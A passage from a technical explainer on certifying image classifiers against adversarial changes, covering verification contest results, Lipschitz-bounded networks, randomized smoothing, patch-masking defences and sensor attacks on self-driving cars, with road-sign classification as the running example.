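| Test images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
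|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Increasing the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the standard CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by about 26 points and its certified accuracy by about 31. A sign classifier with 57% clean accuracy would be useless. Road signs are easier to tell apart than CIFAR-10 objects, so these percentages don't carry over directly, but a similar trade-off is likely.

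Because some cases timed out, it is unclear which CIFAR-10 network is more robust at 2/255. The standard network is robustly correct on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images, and the wide network on between 60.28% and 74.61%, depending on how the timed-out cases would have been resolved. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 cases timed out. Run one after another, the timed-out attempts would take almost 35 days.

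### The 2026 verification contest

VNN-COMP 2026 ran 13 tools on hardware of equal cost. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect result. The organisers scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100 points, which made 2,400 the highest possible total.

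| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranked NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The runner-up in 2026 was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it incurred no penalties.

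SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then tries linear bounds, without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The lack of branching doesn't explain the whole gap, because SuperSimple also competed on fewer benchmarks, but finding counterexamples is much easier to do well than proving robustness.

The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it. They have no similar test for a claimed proof, so an unsound tool can earn points if nobody finds a counterexample. They say a longer-term goal is for tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

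The image benchmarks show how much the outcome depends on the network and on how its authors chose the instances. These are the results for α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Instances | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiably trained networks from the previous table | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Two residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
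| Two small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three binarised traffic-sign networks | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 numbers as input. In 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reported that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Vibecheck solved 16 of the 18 VGG-16 instances, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT solved 15 each. In some of these instances, the attacker could change only one pixel. Verification is much easier when most of the input is fixed, so these results don't imply that a verifier could certify VGG-16 on ordinary test images at a useful radius.

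The vision transformers are much smaller, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The permitted change was also small, an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. Transformers are hard to verify because they multiply computed quantities together and use other functions more complicated than a ReLU. The tool ACT proved all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123.

ACT's score alone is weak evidence that its transformer proofs are right. The benchmark's creators removed nearly all images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. A program that always returned "true" could have scored close to 200. ACT also incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks and proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 instances, against 127 for α,β-CROWN. None of this shows that its transformer proofs are wrong.

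The traffic-sign benchmark is closest to the running example. Its networks classify German road signs into 43 classes and restrict most or all of their weights to +1 and −1, which saves memory and energy in a car. The most accurate network labels 96.45% of the test signs correctly. The benchmark tests three images per network at ℓ∞ radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in brightness steps out of 255. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36. High accuracy on ordinary signs evidently didn't make the networks robust, even to faint noise. The benchmark's description doesn't mention any certified training.

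### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another way to get a deterministic certificate is to limit how fast the scores can change anywhere. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. For the linear classifier from the hand-worked certificate, L is 3, the length of its weight vector, and dividing the score by L gives the same radius, 0.3.

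Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network. In the two-input example, the first layer stretches distances by at most √2, the ReLU units don't stretch them, and the final sum stretches them by at most √2, so the product is 2. The margin of 0.3 at the unaltered input then gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. The ball of this radius contains the box in which each input moves by at most 0.1, because the box's corners are only 0.141 away, so the calculation also proves the original property.

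The product is exact in this example, but it is usually far too large in an ordinary deep network. The direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. Designers avoid the problem by building layers that hardly stretch or shrink anything, so that the whole network has a constant of 1 by construction. The difference between two of its scores then changes by at most √2 times the distance that the input moves, and the certified ℓ2 radius is

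(top score − runner-up score) / √2.

If the scores are 2.0 for "stop" and 1.5 for "yield", and every other score is lower, the radius is about 0.35. The certificate needs only the scores that the network already computes, so it takes almost no extra computation. However, this method gives the layers less freedom to fit the data.

This restriction has hurt performance most on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) addresses it by scaling Lipschitz-bounded networks to more than a billion parameters. On ImageNet, it reports gains over earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks of 8% at an ℓ2 radius of 1 and 3% at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). The two results come from separately trained models.

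More training data also helps. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on such networks, reports that adding artificially generated images raised certified accuracy by up to 8 points. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points, so further gains soon require very large datasets. For empirical robustness, the review reports that the best CIFAR-10 network reaches 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images, and that getting close to the predicted ceiling of about 90% would take on the order of a billion times as much computation.

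### The smoothing theorem

Randomized smoothing starts from any base classifier f. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ independently to every number in the image and asks which class f returns most often:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

The smoothed classifier g is the one that receives the certificate. Suppose that f returns "stop" on noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and any other class with probability at most p_B. The theorem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* then guarantees that g returns "stop" for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

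R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

as long as p_A is larger than p_B. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The other classes together cannot get more than 1 − p_A, so one can use that for p_B. If p is a lower bound on the top class's vote share and exceeds one half, the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

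The proof compares two clouds of noisy images, one centred on x and the other on the altered image x + δ. The clouds overlap, so f cannot return "stop" for almost all of the first and almost none of the second. The theorem has to hold for any f, so the proof considers the worst case, an f that returns "stop" on a share p of the first cloud but on as little as possible of the second.

By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, this worst case is a linear classifier. Its boundary is a flat surface at a right angle to δ, and it returns "stop" on the side away from x + δ. To cover a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by the length of δ reduces the share of "stop" votes to

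Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

The guaranteed share exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, it is about 91% for a change of length 0.5 and about 63% for a change of length 1, and it falls to 50% at length 1.16.

The vote shares alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because the worst-case classifier changes its label just beyond R. For example, with σ = 0.5, the three-pixel linear classifier labels about 72.6% of the noisy copies "stop". Φ⁻¹(0.726) is about 0.6, so R is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is the exact distance to the classifier's decision boundary.

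Real networks are not linear, so the certified radius R is often smaller than the true robust radius. In a test on ImageNet, attacks on a smoothed classifier succeeded for 17% of the certified images with perturbations of up to 1.5R and 53% with perturbations of up to 2R. Stronger attacks might have succeeded more often.

### From votes to a certificate

In practice, the certificate is computed from a sample of votes. The published procedure first uses 100 noisy copies to guess the top class. It then draws a fresh sample, typically of 100,000 copies, and computes a lower confidence bound on that class's vote share. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains, returning no label.

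If 99,000 of 100,000 copies receive the label "stop", the observed share is 0.99 and the 99.9% lower bound is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, using the lower bound instead of the observed share reduces the radius from 1.16 to just under 1.15.

Even a unanimous vote doesn't give an unlimited radius. If the true vote share is p, the chance that all n copies agree is pⁿ. At 99.9% confidence, a unanimous sample therefore rules out only those values of p for which pⁿ is below 0.001, which leaves a lower bound of

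p = 0.001^(1/n).

For n = 100,000 this is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so no image can receive a certified radius above roughly 3.8σ, even if the base classifier returns "stop" for every input. A million samples raise the cap only to about 4.35σ, and 10,000 samples lower it to 3.2σ.

A larger σ raises the cap but destroys more of the image. A base classifier trained only on clean photographs fails on noisy ones, so developers either train on noisy copies or add a denoiser, a second network that removes the noise before classification. The theorem still applies with a denoiser because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier f.

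The certificate applies to the ideal vote g, but a deployed system has to estimate this vote from a sample each time it labels an image. An attacker can exploit this difference without breaking the guarantee, because a perturbation slightly shorter than R may reduce the share of "stop" votes to just over one half, and the system will then often abstain. The certificate would rule out a wrong label but not an abstention, so the car's driving software needs a safe response when the system abstains.

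### Which changes to the vote keep the proof valid

Developers often want to modify the voting procedure, but small changes can invalidate the radius. For example, they may be tempted to discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure, but the theorem requires a probability over all copies. Suppose one copy in ten survives and nine out of ten survivors receive the label "stop". The label's share among survivors is 90%, but only 9% of all copies both survive and receive it.

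*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives a one-dimensional counterexample with σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which receive the first label, and values above 1, which receive the second. At x = −0.1, 57.6% of the values the filter keeps receive the first label. Inserting this share into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, which is too large because the label changes at 0, only 0.1 away. As shares of all noisy copies, including those the filter removes, the two labels receive 18.4% and 13.6%. With these shares as p_A and p_B, the formula gives exactly 0.1.

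The error also occurs outside constructed examples. Khilji and colleagues tested a released confidence filter and found that labels changed within the radii this shortcut produces. They also proved that the class shares among samples that pass the filter cannot alone guarantee any positive radius, because the radius also depends on the filter.

Some images tolerate more noise than others, so another common idea is to choose a different σ for each image. This is unsafe if an attacker's change to the image can also change σ. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove that the certificate remains valid as long as σ stays constant throughout the certified ball. They use one smoothed classifier to choose σ and a second one to label the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, and the total failure probability is at most the sum of the two failure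 probabilities.

The noise can also differ between pixels. Hong, Kundu and colleagues show in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) that the certified region is then an ellipsoid, which extends further in directions with more noise. A fixed pattern with stronger noise near the image edges could therefore cover larger changes to the background than to the sign. The radius of the largest ball inside the region still depends on the pixel with the least noise.

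*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) takes a different shortcut, replacing most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. It reports a certified accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3 (the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all changes), against 29.2% for the best ordinary smoothing method in its comparison. But the smoothing theorem requires bounds on the votes of the actual base classifier, and an approximation without an error bound doesn't provide them. The 76.1% figure therefore shouldn't be ranked alongside ordinary certified accuracies.

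### Certified accuracy with smoothing

The best ImageNet results have improved considerably since 2019, when smoothing reached 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. Sun and colleagues compare four newer classifiers that all use a diffusion model as the denoiser. Two use a fixed noise level and follow a method from 2023. The other two, Multiscale and Dual, choose the noise level σ for each image.

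| Classifier | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The first row contains a zero because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. These certificates use 10,000 samples, so a classifier with σ = 0.5 cannot certify any radius above about 1.6.

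At radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, Dual beats Multiscale, as Sun and colleagues emphasise, but fixed noise with σ = 0.5 beats both. Choosing σ for each image helps mainly when one classifier has to provide some certificates beyond the cap without losing much accuracy at small radii. If the threat model specifies a single radius, a fixed σ chosen for that radius may be better.

The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10. Among these methods, fixed noise gives the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 (57.02%, with σ = 0.25) and at 0.75 (38.20%, with σ = 0.5). Dual gives the highest at a radius of 2, but it is only 6.65%.

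Certified accuracy at a large radius can also mislead on its own. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a classifier with a constant output. If 30% of a test set were stop signs, a program that always returned "stop" would have a certified accuracy of 30% at every radius. Its clean accuracy would also be only 30%, so readers can spot such a program by comparing the two figures.

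### Choosing a method

An ℓ2 certificate also covers any ℓ∞ ball that fits inside the certified ℓ2 ball, so smoothing can be compared with certified training. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of about 0.43 to contain the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. Smoothing certifies 57.02% of the images at the slightly larger radius of 0.5, while the network with certified training reaches 66.04% for the ℓ∞ ball itself. For the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, the ℓ2 radius must be about 1.74. Dual certifies 8.83% of the images at 1.75, while certified training reaches 35.49% for the ℓ∞ ball.

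The deterministic approach has a clear advantage against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives a weaker guarantee here because its ℓ∞ radius is its ℓ2 radius divided by the square root of the number of input dimensions. Smoothing has the advantage when the attacker's change is limited in ℓ2 norm, since the attacker may concentrate it on a few pixels. For example, if one pixel changes by 0.5, an ℓ2 certificate with a radius above 0.5 covers the change, but an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 does not.

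| | Branch-and-bound verifier | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Absolute, for the exact mathematical network | Absolute, for the exact mathematical network | With stated confidence, for the ideal vote |
| Typical perturbation set | ℓ∞ ball | ℓ2 ball | ℓ2 ball |
| Cost of one certificate | Seconds to hours, sometimes with no answer | One run of the network | 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the base classifier |
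| Demands on the classifier | Usually needs certified training | Needs special layers | Must recognise noisy images |
| Large example | VGG-16, 138 million parameters, on 18 selected instances | LipNeXt, over a billion parameters, on ImageNet | 552-million-parameter denoiser and 305-million-parameter classifier, on ImageNet |

The two absolute guarantees assume exact arithmetic, and rounding in the deployed software can undermine them. Smoothing adds a statistical risk. At 99.9% confidence per image, on average up to ten in 10,000 certificates may give too large a radius.

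Computing time matters most if the car needs a certificate for each new photograph while driving. Sun and colleagues measured about 14 seconds per image for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 samples on a powerful graphics card. With only 100 samples, the largest radius it can certify falls to about 1.5σ, and even a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet in 2019. Branch-and-bound is even slower on hard cases. Of the three methods, only the Lipschitz certificate is fast enough to compute with every prediction.

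With the other two, a manufacturer would in practice certify a set of test photographs before the car is sold. The resulting certified accuracy estimates how often the classifier is provably robust on similar photographs.

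## Tampering with sensors and the physical scene

Norm-ball certificates mostly cover small changes spread over the whole image. An attacker with a sticker or a projector changes only a few pixels but can give them any colour. Separate certificates, based on a counting argument, cover this kind of tampering, and for a single sticker they can be stronger than those for faint noise. A similar argument applies to a car with several sensors, as long as the attacker cannot tamper with too many of them.

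### Where an attacker can act

Light from a road sign passes through a camera's lens to a sensor, which converts it into pixel values. An attacker can alter the sign, the light or the sensor's measurement before any digital data exist.

An attacker can alter an object with stickers or the lighting with a projector. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture that covers an object's surface and misleads a pair of cameras from many viewpoints. Projectors can use infrared light, which some cameras record but people cannot see.

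Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection gives a point in space, and together the points form a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. An attacker can add false points with a laser or with electromagnetic interference. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) cites earlier work that created fake objects this way and other work that made real objects disappear.

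A sticker acts on every passing car for as long as it stays on the sign, whereas a projector or laser needs a line of sight and has to follow its target. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues of 121 papers, mostly from 2015 to 2025, reports further limits on lidar injection. Attackers can inject only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and faking an object less than 5 metres from a modern sensor remains difficult.

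### Measured effects

Some cars estimate distance with stereo cameras, which take two pictures from slightly different positions. A near object shifts more between the pictures than a distant one. If the focal length is f pixels and the cameras are B metres apart, a shift of d pixels corresponds to a distance of f·B/d metres. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3, a shift of 30 pixels means the object is 10 metres away.

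Repeated patterns make the shift ambiguous. If an object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match almost as well as the true shift of 30, so the object could appear 15 or 7.5 metres away.

Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities found this weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, as the University of Florida reported in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In one driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. An autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern can cause this error, and so can an ordinary striped fence, without any attacker. The group's defences, tested in simulation and on a real vehicle, include a change to conventional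 algorithms that recognises repeated patterns and prevents a wrong match. The announcement includes no success rates, so it does not establish how often the error happens.

Repetition alone doesn't always work. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) lists repetition as only one of three critical features.

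Khan and Hasan simulated a coordinated attack on a camera and a lidar. They took 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and added a nonexistent car to 200 of them and a nonexistent pedestrian to the other 200, each 20 to 40 metres ahead. Every phantom consisted of an image patch and a cluster of lidar points at the matching position. A detector that combines both sensors reported the phantom with a confidence above 0.5 in 342 scenes (85.5%), 176 with cars and 166 with pedestrians. The mean confidence was 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians.

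This experiment assumes that the physical part of the attack has worked. Khan and Hasan edited recorded data instead of building the hardware, and they copied the phantoms from real objects in other scenes. The 85.5% therefore measures how often the detector accepts convincing data, not how often an attacker could produce such data on a road. They also didn't test a lidar phantom without the matching image patch, so it is unclear how much the patch contributed.

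Combining sensors doesn't automatically neutralise an attack on one of them. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that its system was highly sensitive to attacks on the camera. The radar attacks it tested had much less effect, which the paper attributes to filtering and selective use of the radar measurements.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong manoeuvre

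Most attack studies examine only the perception error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that such an error matters only if it persists through the later stages of the driving software, which combine sensor data, track objects over time, predict their movements and plan a route.

The main example is a lidar attack that creates a phantom vehicle to make a car brake. A phantom directly in front of the car would cause hard braking, but the attack is hardest to carry out at that distance. A moving phantom at medium range is more feasible. If it persists over enough frames, the tracking stage treats it as a real vehicle, and the prediction stage can then extend its path into a collision course, which makes the car brake. The later stages therefore make the error worse instead of filtering it out. The analysis relies on expert judgement about which errors can spread, so it identifies plausible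 routes but doesn't give their probabilities.

Khan, Islam and Hasan, in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, reviewed 48 studies and found that most attack a single sensor. They also found little testing in the real world, a bias towards short evaluations, and no defences that take account of whether the sensors agree. Studies usually focus on perception alone, but *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* tested its textures in a full perception system for driving and reports faulty path planning as well as missed obstacles.

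One misread frame may do no harm if the software combines the sign classifier's outputs over many frames. But a sticker appears in every frame, so the errors are not independent, and averaging over time may not remove them. Without a certificate for the label, the manufacturer has to show that a later stage stops the error.

### Why a small norm ball is the wrong set

In the threat model for the sign, a sticker 10 cm wide could cover a block of 5 by 5 pixels, or 2.4% of the image. If it turns them from black to white, 75 color values change from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance is then 1, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. The ℓ2 distance is √75, or about 8.7, but the earlier smoothing results stopped at a radius of 2. An ℓ2 ball of radius 8.7 would also allow every color value in the image to change by about 40 brightness steps, which no small sticker can cause.

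The ℓ0 norm fits better because it ignores how much each pixel changes. But an ℓ0 ball of radius 25 allows changes to any 25 pixels, and there are about 10^50 ways to choose them. A 5 by 5 square fits into the image in only 28 × 28 = 784 positions. The perturbation set for one sticker is therefore

S(x) = all images that agree with x outside some 5 by 5 square.

The attacker may put any colours inside the square. A proof is possible because the rest of the image stays unchanged.

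### Voting over bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, obtain a certificate by counting votes. Their classifier predicts a label from one narrow band of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out, and each prediction counts as a vote. If the image is 32 pixels wide and the bands are 4 columns wide, one band starts at each column, and bands that pass the right edge continue from the left. This gives 32 overlapping bands and up to 32 votes for a label.

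A patch 5 columns wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands. The other 24 contain no altered pixels, so their votes cannot change. In the worst case, the attacker moves all eight affected votes from the winner to the runner-up. Each move reduces the lead by 2, so the lead falls by at most 16, and any prediction with a lead above 16 is certified.

Suppose "stop" gets 25 votes and "speed limit" gets 7. The lead is 18, and the attacker can at most narrow the vote to 17 against 15, so the label stays "stop". With 24 votes against 8, the attacker could force a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class that comes first in the list, so a lead of exactly 16 guarantees the label only if the leading class comes before the other.

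A computer can count all 32 votes, so this method needs no random sampling, unlike Gaussian smoothing, and its certificate holds with certainty. An earlier defence for ℓ0 balls classified handwritten digits from 45 randomly chosen pixels out of 784. There are about 4 × 10^73 such selections, so it had to rely on a sample. Keeping the visible pixels together also makes them less likely to overlap the patch. In an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, four random pixels include at least one altered pixel 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2 by 2 block.

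The drawback is that the classifier has to recognise an object from a thin strip. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached a certified accuracy of 57.6% for a 5 by 5 patch, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. On ImageNet, with a 42 by 42 patch, certified accuracy was only 13.9% and clean accuracy only 44.6%.

### Double masking

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, hide a small part of the image and show the classifier the rest. For a 5 by 5 patch on a 32 by 32 image, 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels are enough to ensure that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. Neighbouring masks in the 6 by 6 grid start at most 5 pixels apart, so a mask width of 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 pixels guarantees this coverage.

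The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the image once under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask that produced a minority label and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all the results agree with the minority label, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this test, return the most common label from the first step.

Certifying a clean test image requires checking the classifier's prediction under every single mask and every pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 36 single masks and 630 pairs, or 666 combinations. If the classifier is right on all of them, no patch can make the defence return a wrong label for that image.

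The proof covers the three steps at which the defence can return a label. If all the labels in the first step agree, they are correct, because one of the masks hides the patch and gives the true label. In the second step, a wrong minority label cannot pass, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the true label. The third step could return a wrong label only if the true label were in the minority. But the true label would then have passed the second step, because once the first mask hides the patch, the prediction stays correct under every second mask.

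Xiang and colleagues developed a defense that works with any classifier. On ImageNet, it reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

### Road signs and recent results

Double masking does badly on road signs unless the classifier is specially trained. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Two normally trained networks reached certified accuracies of only 1.7% and 4.8%. For the smaller network, masks at the edge of the image caused errors on about 3% of signs, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. The central masks hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80, and none of the 651 speed limit images received a certificate.

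Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by pairs of the same masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%. The proof is still valid because the defence itself didn't change. However, when the masks hide the digits, a network has to use other cues, and the experiment doesn't test whether these cues work on roads outside the dataset. The experiment covers 2,000 test images, one training run per setting and digital patches only.

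When the images were attacked with optimised patches, the larger network's accuracy was 74.6% with the original defence and 85.7% with the new training. These patches targeted the undefended network, so an attack designed for the defence could lower accuracy further. The certified accuracy of 60.0% also holds against such attacks.

A photograph the car takes on the road needs its own certificate, and it may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows why one cannot simply repeat the check on this photograph with the unmasked prediction in place of the true label. If a patch has changed the prediction for a certifiable sign, the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, so the predictions disagree and the check always fails.

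MRCert avoids this problem by using up to four masks at once. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide. Among the patched images that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned and certified the correct label for 35.1%. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. MRCert assumes that the car's photograph contains at most one patch and that the classifier would have labelled the clean scene correctly.

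*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch. Its method uses only one round of masks and covers every patch position exactly six times. If the labels disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the most common label if there is none. The theorems in the main text prove the coverage but not that this rule returns the right label. Suppose the classifier also gives the true label under one mask that leaves the patch visible. That label then appears seven times, and the rule falls back on the most common label, which the attacker may control. The table below therefore omits the 75.5%.

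| Test images | Defence | Pixels under the patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Voting over bands | 2.4% | 83.8% | 57.6% | Levine and Feizi |
| CIFAR-10 | PatchCleanser | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% | Lyu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | PatchCleanser | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% | Xiang and colleagues |
| ImageNet | PatchCURE | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
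| ImageNet | MRCert | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% | Zhou and colleagues |
| German road signs | PatchCleanser, normal training | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% | Saxena and colleagues |
| German road signs | PatchCleanser, training with masks | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% | Saxena and colleagues |

The 89.1% on CIFAR-10 is far above the 35.49% that certified training reached for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Part of the difference comes from a larger network pretrained on ImageNet. But a defence against patches can also rely on almost all of the image being untouched, whereas faint noise can change every pixel.

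All these figures are for a single square patch of limited size. Two patches require a different certificate, and Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCURE certifies no ImageNet image against two patches 48 pixels wide.

Detecting a patch is easier than recovering the correct label. A detector can raise an alarm whenever a single mask changes the prediction. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can then trigger the alarm on purpose and leave the car without a label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested such detectors on road signs and other images. The gap between the detectors' certified robustness and their robustness to actual attacks was much smaller on ImageNet than on road signs.

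### Redundant sensors

The counting argument for bands also applies to sensors. Suppose five sensors measure the distance to an obstacle and an attacker controls at most two of them. The car sorts the five readings and uses the middle one, the median. At least one of the three lowest readings and at least one of the three highest must be untampered, so the median cannot fall outside the range of the untampered readings.

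For example, suppose the honest readings are 19.9, 20.1 and 20.3 metres. If the attacker sets the other two to 2 metres, the median is 19.9 metres, while the average is only 12.9. If a third reading were also falsified to 2 metres, the median would be 2 metres. In general, the median of n readings tolerates k false ones if n is at least 2k + 1. This guarantees only that the median stays within the range of the honest readings. If fog makes those range from 15 to 30 metres, the attacker may be able to push the median to either end.

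Labels need a vote instead of a median. If an attacker can change k votes, the winning label must lead by more than 2k votes, as with the bands. With five classifiers and two corrupted votes, all five must agree before the attack. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong, so *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* suggests using consistency over time as additional evidence.

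### Certificates for multi-sensor models

Taking the median assumes that the attacker leaves some sensors untouched. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who alters part of the data from every sensor. The attacker can set at most r₁ elements from the first sensor, r₂ from the second, and so on, to any values. An element can be a pixel, a video frame or a lidar point.

MMCert repeatedly draws a random subset of elements from each sensor, classifies it and takes a vote. If q is the probability that a subset contains no altered element, the attack can affect at most a share 1 − q of the votes. Let p_A be a lower bound on the top label's vote share and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. Apart from a small rounding correction, the label is certified if

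p_A − p_B ≥ 2(1 − q).

This is the same argument as for the bands, with probabilities in place of counts.

Wang and colleagues tested MMCert on emotion recognition from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, with 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames in each random subset. If the attacker changes eight frames of each kind, the probability q that a subset contains no changed frames is about 0.68 × 0.90 = 0.61, so the top label needs a lead of 78 percentage points. MMCert certified more than 40% of the test samples in this case, against 0% for an earlier method that draws from both sensors' data as one pool. With ten changed frames of each kind, the required lead is 93 points. The 100 subsets they drew are too few to establish this lead even if the vote is unanimous, and the certified accuracy was 0%.

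They also applied MMCert to a model that finds the road from a camera image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. When they drew 9,000 pixels from the camera image and 1,000 from the depth image, an attacker who changes 25 pixels in each raises the required lead to 84 points. A 25-pixel patch would be tiny. The limit is so tight because the certificate allows the altered pixels to lie anywhere. The certificate also offers no protection if the attacker controls a whole sensor, because q is then 0.

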